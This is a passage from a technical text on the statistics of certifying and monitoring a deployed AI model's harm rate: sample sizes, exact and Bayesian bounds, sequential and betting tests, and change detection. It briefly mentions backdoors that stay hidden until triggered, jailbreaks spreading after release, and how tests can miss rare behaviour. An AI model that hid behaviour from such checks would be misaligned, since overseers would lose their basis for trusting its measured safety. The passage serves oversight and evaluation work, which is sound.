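The simplest rule is to pass the assistant only if the sample contains no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, then *n* independent conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep false acceptance at 5% or less, an assistant exactly at the limit *L* must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-L)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-L)}$$

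Worse assistants pass even less often, so the evaluator only has to check the rate at the limit. For the example's limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 conversations.

| Limit | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

The example assistant would need three months to produce enough conversations for the last row, and someone would have to judge them all. The required sample size doesn't depend on traffic, though. A random sample of 2,995 clean conversations supports the same claim about a service with a million conversations a month as about one with a billion.

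The numbers in the table are all close to 3/*L*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *L*) is about −*L* when *L* is small. The 95% upper confidence bound after *n* clean conversations is about 3/*n*, by the same approximation. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented in 1983 in the medical article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

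A clean-sample test often fails good models, although it rarely passes bad ones. The good model, with a true rate of 0.05%, passes with probability 0.9995 to the power of 2,995, or 22%. A model with a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the promised rate, passes 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a model needs a harm rate of about 0.0035%, or 1 in 28,000.

An imperfect judge makes this worse. The model judge from the previous section flags 0.145% of the good model's conversations, so if every flag counted as a failure, the good model would pass only 1.3% of the time. Even if people check the flags, the judge misses a tenth of the harm. For an assistant at the 0.1% limit, people would confirm harm in only 0.09% of conversations, so the evaluator would need 3,328 clean conversations instead of 2,995.

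Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) measures the value of a clean sample by comparing two possible harm rates. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the worse rate divided by its probability at the better rate. For 2,995 clean conversations and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.050/0.224, or about 0.22, so the result favours the better rate by a factor of about 4.5. This is weaker evidence than "95% confidence" suggests, because even a model with the better rate would produce a clean sample only about 22% of the time.

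Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each error would be. Suppose both rates are equally plausible beforehand, and releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. The likelihood ratio of the worse rate to the better one should then be at most 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean conversations. The better model would produce that many clean conversations in a row only 1% of the time.

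By the same calculation, one harmful conversation in 2,995 still favours the better rate by a factor of about 2.2, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce about three on average. But an assistant with that result fails the clean-sample test, which allows no harmful conversations.

### Allowing some harmful conversations

With a larger sample, the evaluator can allow up to *c* harmful conversations and still keep false acceptance at 5%. The sample size has to satisfy

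$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k}\le 0.05$$

The left side is the chance that an assistant exactly at the limit passes. For a limit of 0.1%, some solutions (slightly rounded up) are:

| Harmful conversations allowed | Sample size | Model at 0.05% passes | Model at 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,550 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,450 | 82% | almost always |
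| 22 | 31,450 | 95% | almost always |

Twelve harmful conversations is the smallest allowance that lets the good model pass at least 80% of the time. In 2,995 conversations, an assistant at the limit produces 3 harmful ones on average and the good model produces 1.5, so the two are hard to tell apart. In 19,450 conversations, the averages are 19.5 and 9.7, and the difference is much easier to detect. A larger sample with some harm in it can be stronger evidence than a smaller clean one. Finding 10 harmful conversations in 19,450 favours a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of about 16, while finding none in 2,995 favours it by a factor of 4.5.

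A test is fully described by its probability of passing at each possible true rate, which industrial inspectors plot as an operating characteristic curve. The points below compare the clean-sample test with the one that allows 12.

| True harm rate | 0 harmful in 2,995 | At most 12 harmful in 19,450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 82% |
| 0.07% | 12% | 40% |
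| 0.1% (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

The larger test is better on both sides of the limit. But it still fails a model with a rate of 0.07% about 60% of the time, even though that rate is below the limit. The closer a model's rate is to the limit, the more conversations it takes to show that the rate is below it. The evaluator would need about 600,000 conversations, more than half the month's traffic, to pass a model at 0.09% in 80% of tests while keeping false acceptance at 5%. An operator with such a model should probably improve it instead of testing it more.

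Twelve in 19,450 is a sample rate of 0.062%, well below the limit. An assistant with 15 harmful conversations would have a sample rate of 0.077% and still fail. Failing means only that the test did not show that the assistant kept the promise, not that the assistant broke it.

The test is much more lenient if it requires proof of a breach rather than proof of compliance. The rule for declaring a breach in the section on formal criteria required at least 6 harmful conversations out of 2,000. If the operator treated anything less as a pass, an assistant with a harm rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would pass 79% of the time. The rule keeps the risk of a wrongful accusation low but gives users little protection.

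A "5% significance level" is therefore ambiguous. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, compares a limit with half the limit, as the example here does, and restricts the risk of both errors. Its starting hypothesis is that the system is at half the limit, so its significance level is the risk of false rejection. It would be the risk of false acceptance if the starting hypothesis were that the system is at or above the limit. Readers need to know which error the 5% refers to and how large the other one is.

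### Intervals near zero

An evaluator can also pass the assistant if the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is at most 0.1%. With the Clopper-Pearson method, this is the same test as before. Twelve harmful conversations in 19,450 give a bound just under 0.1%, and 13 give 0.106%. Other methods give different bounds, especially when the count is close to zero.

For a one-sided upper bound, the normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample rate. If a sample contains no harmful conversations, its rate and estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed one, also gives zero, because redrawing harmless conversations never produces a harmful one.

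Wilson's method calculates the standard error from the rate it is testing instead of from the sample rate. Its upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

$$p-\hat p=1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This bound stays above zero when *p̂* is zero. The method still relies on a bell curve, so its 5% error rate is only approximate.

A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, observing *k* harmful conversations in *n* gives a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution for the true rate. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 100% and gives Beta(½ + *k*, ½ + *n* − *k*). In both cases the bound is the value with 95% of the distribution below it.

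| Method | Bound from 0 in 2,000 | Bound from 3 in 2,000 | Clean conversations needed for a 0.1% limit | False acceptance at the limit with that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.29% | 1 | 99.9% |
| Wilson | 0.135% | 0.375% | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.150% | 0.387% | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.150% | 0.387% | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.096% | 0.351% | 1,920 | 15% |

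With the normal approximation, any assistant would pass after a single harmless conversation. 2,000 clean conversations are enough in one of the two Bayesian rows but not the other, although statisticians describe both priors as uninformative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns about such conflicts and argues for priors that express what people know.

An informative prior can save a lot of reading. A Beta(1, 2000) prior has the same effect as already seeing about 2,000 clean conversations, so the evaluator would need only 995 more. This prior could be reasonable if an earlier test of the same model had produced those clean conversations. It would be hard to defend for a new model, especially if the operator who made the promise also chose the prior.

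### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal approximation for language model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* accepts it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advises against it for small ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.) Miller also says that the theorem requires a large number of questions. One of his invented examples is a model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 maths questions correctly, and all the methods in the table would give nearly the same interval for it.

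Its own evidence comes from simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. But the simulation drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero. For rare harms the approximation is much worse, even with far more data. With 2,000 conversations and a true rate of 0.05%, 37% of samples contain no harm and give an interval from zero to zero, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

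The number of harmful conversations therefore matters more than the total number. Even 19,450 conversations are not quite enough for the normal approximation. With it, the evaluator would pass an assistant with up to 13 harmful conversations instead of up to 12, and false acceptance would rise from 5% to 8%. Miller's advice is right for accuracies well away from 0 and 100%, but for harm rates, the warning in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* applies at sample sizes far beyond the "few hundred" in its full title.

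*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and describes Clopper-Pearson intervals as too wide. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but when testing a safety limit, the extra width guarantees a false acceptance rate of at most 5%. In the clean-sample test, Clopper-Pearson requires only 11% more conversations than Wilson's method.

Exact bounds can become too cautious when an evaluator combines them. Suppose an assistant's traffic is evenly divided between ten languages, and the evaluator finds no harm in 300 conversations in each. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for each language. Averaging these bounds gives 1% for the whole assistant, but pooling the 3,000 conversations gives 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how this caution compounds and can make comparisons between risks inconsistent. To bound the overall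 rate, the evaluator should pool the counts before calculating the bound. The 1% bounds still apply to claims about a single language.

### Estimating the rate to within a margin

Sometimes the operator wants to know the harm rate itself, for instance to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ahmadian and Torfah use for averages in their logic, limits the chance of a larger error for any scores between 0 and 1:

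$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and *ε* to 0.0005 gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.0005^2}\approx 7{,}380{,}000$$

That is more than seven months of the assistant's traffic. A calculation with the normal approximation and an expected rate of 0.1% gives

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.001\times 0.999}{0.0005^2}\approx 15{,}350$$

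Most of this 480-fold gap comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where a yes-or-no label has its largest variance, 0.25. At a rate of 0.1%, the variance is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. The remaining factor of about 1.9 arises because Hoeffding's guarantee holds for every sample size and does not rely on a bell-curve approximation.

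The smaller number assumes a rate of about 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, 15,350 conversations give a margin of about 0.16 percentage points, three times as wide as planned. A Clopper-Pearson interval computed from the actual count is valid at any true rate, so guessing too low only makes the interval wider. For harm rates, it is therefore usually reasonable to plan with the expected variance and report an exact interval. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the evaluator needs a guaranteed margin and knows nothing about the rate beforehand.

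A fixed margin can also be misleading for a rare event. An estimate of 0.05% with a margin of 0.05 points is consistent with almost no harm and with a harm rate at the limit. To get a margin of 10% of the rate, the evaluator has to find about 384 harmful conversations (1.96² divided by 0.1²), whatever the rate. At a rate of 0.05%, that takes about 770,000 conversations.

### Comparing two versions

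An operator who has retrained the assistant may want to know whether the new version is safer than the old one. If the evaluator draws *n* conversations from each version, and the two samples are independent, the number needed is about

$$n=(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

For a one-sided error of 5%, *z_α* is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, *z_β* is 0.842. To distinguish rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the evaluator needs about 37,000 conversations from each version, or 74,000 in total. That is nearly four times the 19,450 needed to test one version against a fixed limit with similar error rates, because each version needs its own sample and the uncertainty in both rates roughly doubles the variance of the comparison. For rates ten times as high, 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates 3,679 prompts for each version, about a tenth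 as many.

The harm-rate comparison needs many more samples than Miller's example of measuring ability. He finds that 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in average scores with 80% power, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The harm-rate comparison concerns a difference 60 times smaller, which would take 3,600 times as many samples if the variance were the same. Because the variance of a rare event is much smaller, each version actually needs about 38 times as many.

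If the evaluator gives both versions the same prompts, some of the variance may cancel. Miller shows that the sum of variances in the formula falls by 2Cov(*x_A*, *x_B*), where *x_A* and *x_B* are the two versions' harm probabilities on the same prompt. For rare harms, the reduction depends on how concentrated the harm is. Suppose all of it comes from 0.2% of prompts, where the old version is harmful half the time and the new one a quarter of the time. The overall rates are again 0.1% and 0.05%, but about 25,000 shared prompts are enough instead of 37,000 for each version. If the harm comes from 2% of prompts, with probabilities of 5% and 2.5%, sharing prompts reduces the number needed by only about 3%.

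The choice of method matters again when there are few harmful conversations. Suppose the old version produces 3 in 2,000 and the new one produces 1 in 2,000. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide four harmful conversations at least this unevenly in the new version's favour 31% of the time. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives an 81% probability that the new version is safer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends the Bayesian method for small samples because Fisher's test is overly cautious. The 81% is easier to interpret, but it is still weak evidence, and it depends on a prior that treats the two versions' rates as unrelated.

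A successful comparison doesn't show that the new version is within its limit. If the operator promised a harm rate of at most 0.1%, a version whose rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2% would be much safer than before but still cause twice as much harm as promised.

### When some harms are much worse than others

A harm rate counts a rude reply and fatal medical advice equally. An operator may therefore prefer to score each conversation by the severity of its harm and limit the average score. But a few extreme conversations can determine the true average and still be missing from almost every sample.

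Suppose the good model's ordinary harms, in 0.05% of conversations, each have a cost of 10. They add 0.005 to the average cost of a conversation. Now suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 also causes a disaster with a cost of 10,000. Disasters add

$$0.00001\times 10{,}000=0.1$$

to the average, 20 times as much as all the other harms together. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains no disaster with probability 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. In those samples, the estimated average will be around 0.005, when the true value is 0.105. If the sample does contain a disaster, that one conversation adds 1 to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased, since its average over many samples is correct, but hardly any single sample gives a figure close to the truth.

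The usual error bars do not reveal the problem. Romano and Wolf (2000) show in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that both normal and bootstrap intervals can miss the true mean almost every time. They use a similar example, a quantity that is nearly always 0 and very rarely 1. The intervals can fail this way at any sample size, because an event can always be rare enough to be missing from the sample.

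If costs have a known maximum, dividing every cost by it puts the data between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound. With a maximum of 10,000 and a margin of 0.05, it requires about 74 billion conversations, while a calculation with the actual variance, about 1,000, gives 1.5 million. The gap is wider than for the harm rate because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a worst case in which half of all conversations end in disaster, which is even further from reality.

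Better methods adapt to the data. Romano and Wolf construct an interval for data with known bounds that is valid at every sample size and, in large samples, nearly as narrow as the normal one. An older method by Anderson also guarantees its coverage, but for evenly spread data it needs nearly six times as many samples for the same width. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) analyses another interval that holds at every sample size and becomes efficient as the sample grows. (Inadmissible means that some other interval is at least as good in every case and better in some.)

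However, no valid method can avoid the rule of three. Suppose all 10,000 sampled conversations have zero cost. An assistant that causes a disaster in slightly under 0.03% of its conversations would produce such a sample more than 5% of the time, and its average cost would be nearly 3. A valid 95% upper bound must therefore be at least about 3, which is the maximum cost times 3/*n*. To lower the bound to 0.2, the evaluator would need about 150,000 conversations, all with zero cost. An assistant that caused only the disasters, with a true average of 0.1, would produce such a sample only 22% of the time, the same as the good model's chance of passing the clean-sample test.

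A severity scale from 0 to 10 makes the statistics easier, but it may hide how much worse the worst harms are. If a rude reply scores 1 and a death scores 10, one death adds as much to the average as ten rude replies. A sample can then estimate the average score precisely while leaving total suffering almost unknown.

### Averages without a maximum

If the severity of harm has no known maximum, no number of samples can establish an upper bound on its average without some other assumption. This result comes from *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956). In Romano and Wolf's formulation, if an interval for the mean is certain to be finite for even one distribution, its guaranteed coverage over all distributions with a finite mean is zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to explain why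 methods that assume nothing else about the distribution need bounded outcomes.

The proof changes the system in a way that a sample is unlikely to reveal. Suppose an evaluator has a method that reads 10,000 conversations and nearly always reports an upper bound of at most 0.2 for the assistant with an average harm score of 0.105. Now suppose the assistant is changed so that one conversation in a million, chosen at random, has a harm score of 1 billion. The average rises to about 1,000. But 99% of samples of 10,000 contain none of the changed conversations, so the evaluator sees the same kind of data as before and still nearly always reports a bound of at most 0.2. If the evaluator reads more conversations, the method fails in the same way when the disaster is rarer and more harmful.

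The original theorem allows values to be arbitrarily large in both directions, but costs can't fall below zero. In *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, Chen (2023) sets out to prove a version for non-negative quantities, which still rules out any useful upper bound. A harm rate doesn't have this problem because each label is either 0 or 1.

If costs can't be negative but have no assumed maximum, a sample can still refute a promise about their average, though it can't confirm one. Suppose the promised average is at most 0.1. If that is true, no more than 1 conversation in 100,000 can have a cost of 10,000 or more, since any more would push the average above 0.1 on their own. The chance of finding two or more such conversations in a sample of 10,000 is then at most 0.5%, so finding two would be strong evidence against the promise. *Finite-sample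 nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops more general tests for non-negative data with no maximum and possibly infinite variance.

To confirm it, the operator has to make an assumption about the tail (the rare and very costly cases), such as a maximum cost or a limit on the variance. If the variance is at most 1,000, for example, the standard error for 10,000 conversations is at most 0.32. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that the evaluator must know such a limit beforehand and that a weaker limit can replace it, but some limit is still needed. The sample can't supply it. In the example, disasters account for nearly all of the variance, and 90% of samples of 10,000 conversations contain no disaster.

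An operator could instead set two limits, one on the average harm with each conversation's harm capped at 100, and one on the probability that a conversation's harm exceeds 100. After 10,000 conversations without any harm, the upper bound on the capped average is 0.03 instead of 3. The second limit applies to an ordinary harm rate, so a limit of 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 conversations without a harm above 100. Neither limit restricts how large those harms can be, so the operator needs evidence from outside the sample to bound their size.

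## Testing while outputs keep arriving

With a fixed-sample test, the evaluator can draw a conclusion only after labelling the whole sample. But conversations arrive all month, and the evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. After a release, the operator also wants to learn quickly if the harm rate has risen. Sequential tests allow decisions along the way while controlling the chance of error.

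### Why repeated looks raise false acceptance

Suppose an evaluator recalculates the 95% upper confidence bound after every conversation and passes the assistant as soon as the bound falls to 0.1%. The assistant then passes if it has no harmful conversations in the first 2,995, or one in the first 4,750, and so on. Each of these rules has a false acceptance rate of 5% on its own. Together they have a higher one, because a pass ends the test but a disappointing result only leads to more sampling. An assistant exactly at the limit gets many chances to be lucky:

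| Evaluator gives up after | Chance that an assistant at the limit has passed |
|---|---|
| 2,995 conversations | 5% |
| 4,750 | 7.6% |
| 10,550 | 13% |
| 19,450 | 17% |

If the evaluator kept testing indefinitely, the assistant would be certain to pass eventually. Checking after every batch instead of every conversation slows the increase in the chance of passing but doesn't prevent it. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

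Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measured the same effect on false alarms. They compared each of three language models with itself, so any detected change was an error, and ran an ordinary 5% test after every 25 samples, up to 4,000. For two of the models, the test detected a change in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%). A test with a true error rate of 5% would produce at least that many errors 34% of the time, so the calculation in the table is stronger evidence.

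Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, also found greatly inflated error rates when they repeated an uncorrected test on each new batch. One remedy they tried was to halve the permitted error with each batch, using 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total can't exceed 5%. But by the tenth batch the permitted error is only 0.005%, so a good assistant that didn't pass on the early batches would need very strong evidence to pass later.

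### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a better solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific rates, here 0.1% for a bad model and 0.05% for a good one. After *n* conversations, of which *x* are harmful, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio of the bad rate to the good one:

$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{0.001}{0.0005}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{n-x}$$

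The ratio starts at 1. Each harmful conversation doubles it, and each harmless one lowers it by about 0.05%. The evaluator fails the assistant if the ratio rises to an upper boundary, passes it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise draws another conversation. With 5% false acceptance and 20% false rejection, Wald's boundaries are

$$\text{fail if }\Lambda_n\ge\frac{0.95}{0.20}=4.75,\qquad \text{pass if }\Lambda_n\le\frac{0.05}{0.80}=0.0625$$

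The lower boundary is 1/16, so the good model is 16 times as likely as the bad one to produce a sample that ends there. If 80% of the good model's samples end there, 5% of the bad model's do. The remaining 20% of the good model's samples and 95% of the bad model's end at the upper boundary, which is therefore 95/20, or 4.75.

An assistant with no harmful conversations passes after 5,542 conversations, and each harmful one delays the pass by about 1,385 conversations. The assistant fails if three of the first 1,044 are harmful. If the evaluator has found 3 in 2,000, as in the running example, the ratio is about 2.9 and sampling continues.

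To estimate the average sample size, one divides the average logarithm of the ratio at the end of the test by its average change per conversation. For the good model this gives

$$\frac{0.2\ln 4.75+0.8\ln 0.0625}{0.0005\ln 2+0.9995\ln(0.999/0.9995)}=\frac{-1.906}{-0.0001536}\approx 12{,}400$$

For the bad model the same calculation gives 1.342/0.0001933, or about 6,900. The fixed test needs 19,450 for both.

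These figures assume that the ratio stops exactly on a boundary, but the last harmful conversation doubles it and usually pushes it past 4.75. Allowing for this gives averages of about 13,400 and 8,100, with 16% false rejection and 5.3% false acceptance. An evaluator who must guarantee at most 5% false acceptance can lower the pass boundary from 0.0625 to 0.05.

Wald's test needs fewer conversations on average, but a single run can take longer than the fixed test. An assistant with 11 harmful conversations in 19,450 passes the fixed test, but its ratio is then 0.12, so Wald's test may need more conversations to reach a result. The saving is largest for very bad models, and one with a harm rate of 0.2% fails after about 2,000 conversations on average.

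### Betting against a harm rate

Wald's test requires the evaluator to name a good rate and a bad rate in advance. Newer methods, which use e-values, are more flexible and stay valid no matter when or why the evaluator stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

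Here the hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 0.1%. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each conversation, chooses a stake *λ* between 0 and 1. The conversation then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$1+\lambda\,(0.001-x)$$

where *x* is now 1 if that conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the true rate is *p*, the average multiplier is 1 + *λ*(0.001 − *p*). This is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so no choice of stakes can make money on average.

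With a stake of 0.5, a harmless first conversation increases the wealth to 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 1.0005. If the second conversation is harmful, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.5005, and the wealth falls to 1.0005 × 0.5005, or about 0.5008. After 2,000 conversations, 3 of them harmful, the wealth would be 0.34.

The evaluator passes the assistant if the wealth ever reaches 20. By Ville's inequality (1939), a bettor who can't make money on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. Because this bound covers the whole sequence of bets, the evaluator can check after every conversation, pause for any reason and resume later, while keeping the chance of false acceptance at or below 5%.

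With a stake of 0.5, the wealth reaches 20 after 5,993 clean conversations, twice as many as the fixed clean-sample test needs. A stake of 1 reduces that to 2,998, but a single harmful conversation then destroys 99.9% of the wealth, and recovering it takes about 6,900 clean ones. Stakes near 0.5 are best if the true rate is 0.05%, and the multipliers are then almost exactly the inverse of those in Wald's ratio.

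With that stake, the good model passes after about 19,500 conversations on average. This is no faster than the fixed test, but the good model is certain to pass eventually, whereas the fixed test fails it 18% of the time. However, the bet has no rule for giving up. A model at 0.07% needs about 200,000 conversations on average, and a model at 0.08% may never pass. To declare a breach, the evaluator needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the rate is within the limit.

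### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. The evaluator imagines a separate bettor for every possible harm rate, each betting that the true rate is lower. A rate stays in the interval until the bettor against it reaches a wealth of 20. The bettor against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval, from the first conversation onwards, contains the true rate.

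This protection makes the intervals wider. Each bettor in the table sets stakes as if the true rate were half the rate they are betting against.

| Harmful conversations | Upper bound, sample size fixed beforehand | Upper bound, valid at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 3 in 2,000 | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| 12 in 19,450 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

An assistant with 12 harmful conversations in 19,450 passes the fixed test but not this one. Bounds from this simple strategy also eventually stop improving as the sample grows. For a model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, the bound settles near 0.07%. Practical methods therefore adjust the stakes as results come in. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, produces intervals that shrink as fast as ordinary ones, apart from a logarithmic factor.

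If the evaluator knows the sample size and will look at the results only once, a fixed test is the better choice. A confidence sequence is wider, but it is the better choice when the evaluator can't say in advance when the test will end.

### Sequential tests on AI systems

Richter and colleagues used betting to detect changes in a language model's behaviour. Their test sends the same prompts to an approved model and a possibly altered one, scores each answer, and bets that the two sets of scores differ. A small neural network trained on earlier batches chooses the bets. If the models behave alike, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm.

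The main experiment compared the toxicity of answers from three open models with that of answers from ten altered versions of each, made by removing the model's safety training. It included 48 repetitions for each version, with up to 2,000 samples per repetition. The test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for versions that had changed more. In a comparison of two models' translations, about 100 samples were nearly always enough.

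These numbers are much smaller than those for the example assistant because the changes were easier to detect. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 1, so every answer provides some information, while almost every conversation with the assistant gets the same label, "harmless". Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. A few hundred prompts would rarely reveal a doubling of the harm rate from 0.05% to 0.1%.

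A harmless update can change a model's wording, so an evaluator may also want to tolerate small differences. Richter and colleagues added a tolerance to their test to allow for this. They set it, for example, to the difference caused by changing the sampling settings, so that only larger shifts count.

Chugg and colleagues audited credit, census and insurance models for fairness. Their bettor wagers that a model's average prediction differs between two groups, such as men and women who would all repay a loan. The multiplier is 1 + *λ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁), where *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the predictions for one person from each group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. In most comparisons, betting found unfairness sooner than batch tests with the halving correction, while keeping false alarms at the intended level. It also worked on data that over-represented some regions after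 the team reweighted the people sampled, but this required more people.

Two projects from 2026 try to reduce the number of labels needed. *CELEUS* uses a cheap model to predict the results for a large pool of unlabelled examples, then collects labels mainly where the prediction looks unreliable. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labels than competing methods. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results to choose benchmark questions. In their preliminary experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules.

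For a harm rate, much depends on whether the claim is about the pool itself. *CELEUS* widens its interval when the claim covers the population behind the pool. With a pool of 1 million conversations and half of the 5% error reserved for this step, the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2\times 1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.0015$$

or 0.15 percentage points, more than the assistant's whole limit. If the promise covers exactly last month's million conversations, no correction is needed.

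The calculations for the assistant again assume that the conversations are independent. For grouped data, the evaluator can use a sequential method such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026).

### When old samples still count

After a release, the operator may update the model, new users may bring different requests, and someone may publish a jailbreak that thousands of people copy. Conversations from before such a change are evidence about the earlier system or mix of requests, not the current one.

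Suppose the evaluator found 5 harmful conversations in 10,000 before an update and 4 in 2,000 after it. The pooled rate is 9 in 12,000, or 0.075%, which is within the limit, but the new version's sample rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. The more old conversations the pool includes, the less the new version's results affect the pooled rate.

Pooling old and new samples is reasonable if the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters, the judge and the mix of users have all stayed the same. It is also reasonable if the promise covers the average over the whole period, as long as each version is weighted by its share of traffic. Finding no significant difference between the old and new samples is not enough to justify pooling, because a test on small samples would usually miss even a doubling of the harm rate.

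The evaluator should therefore restart the test for a new version, resetting Wald's ratio or the bettor's wealth to 1. But an operator whose assistant is exactly at the limit could then make a trivial update after every failed test and try again. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%. To prevent this, the operator and evaluator should agree beforehand which changes justify a new test.

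There is little official guidance on such questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, collects views from three workshops and 87 papers. Participants asked how often to monitor and when to re-evaluate, which the report leaves as open questions. The report also describes a need for performance baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review, but it doesn't provide a statistical procedure for setting them. The theory of change detection provides one.

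### Speed against false alarms

Wald's ratio works poorly as a long-running alarm. After 100,000 conversations at the good rate, it would typically have fallen to about 2 in 10 million. If the harm rate then doubled, it would take about 80,000 more conversations just to bring the ratio back to 1.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The ratio is then always ready to rise, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. The evaluator's main choice is the threshold:

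| Threshold | Average conversations between false alarms at 0.05% | Average conversations to detect a rise to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45,000 | 7,400 |
| 32 | 233,000 | 14,200 |
| 128 | 1 million | 21,300 |

If the evaluator labels 2,000 conversations a day, a threshold of 8 detects the doubling in about four days but causes a false alarm roughly every three weeks. A threshold of 128 takes about eleven days and causes a false alarm every year and a half. The test detects larger changes much faster. If a new jailbreak raised the rate to 1%, the test would detect it within about 800 conversations even at the highest threshold, which is less than half a day's sample.

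Any such detector will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator has to decide how many to tolerate. That depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm every three weeks may be acceptable if somebody merely reads a few hundred more conversations, but probably not if the operator withdraws the model.

Chugg and colleagues also tested their betting method on a change, using a fair model for 400 steps and then switching to an unfair one. The method detected the change without excess false alarms, because its stakes stay small while the groups look alike and grow when a difference appears. Unlike CUSUM, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But it may miss a gap that closes soon after it opens.

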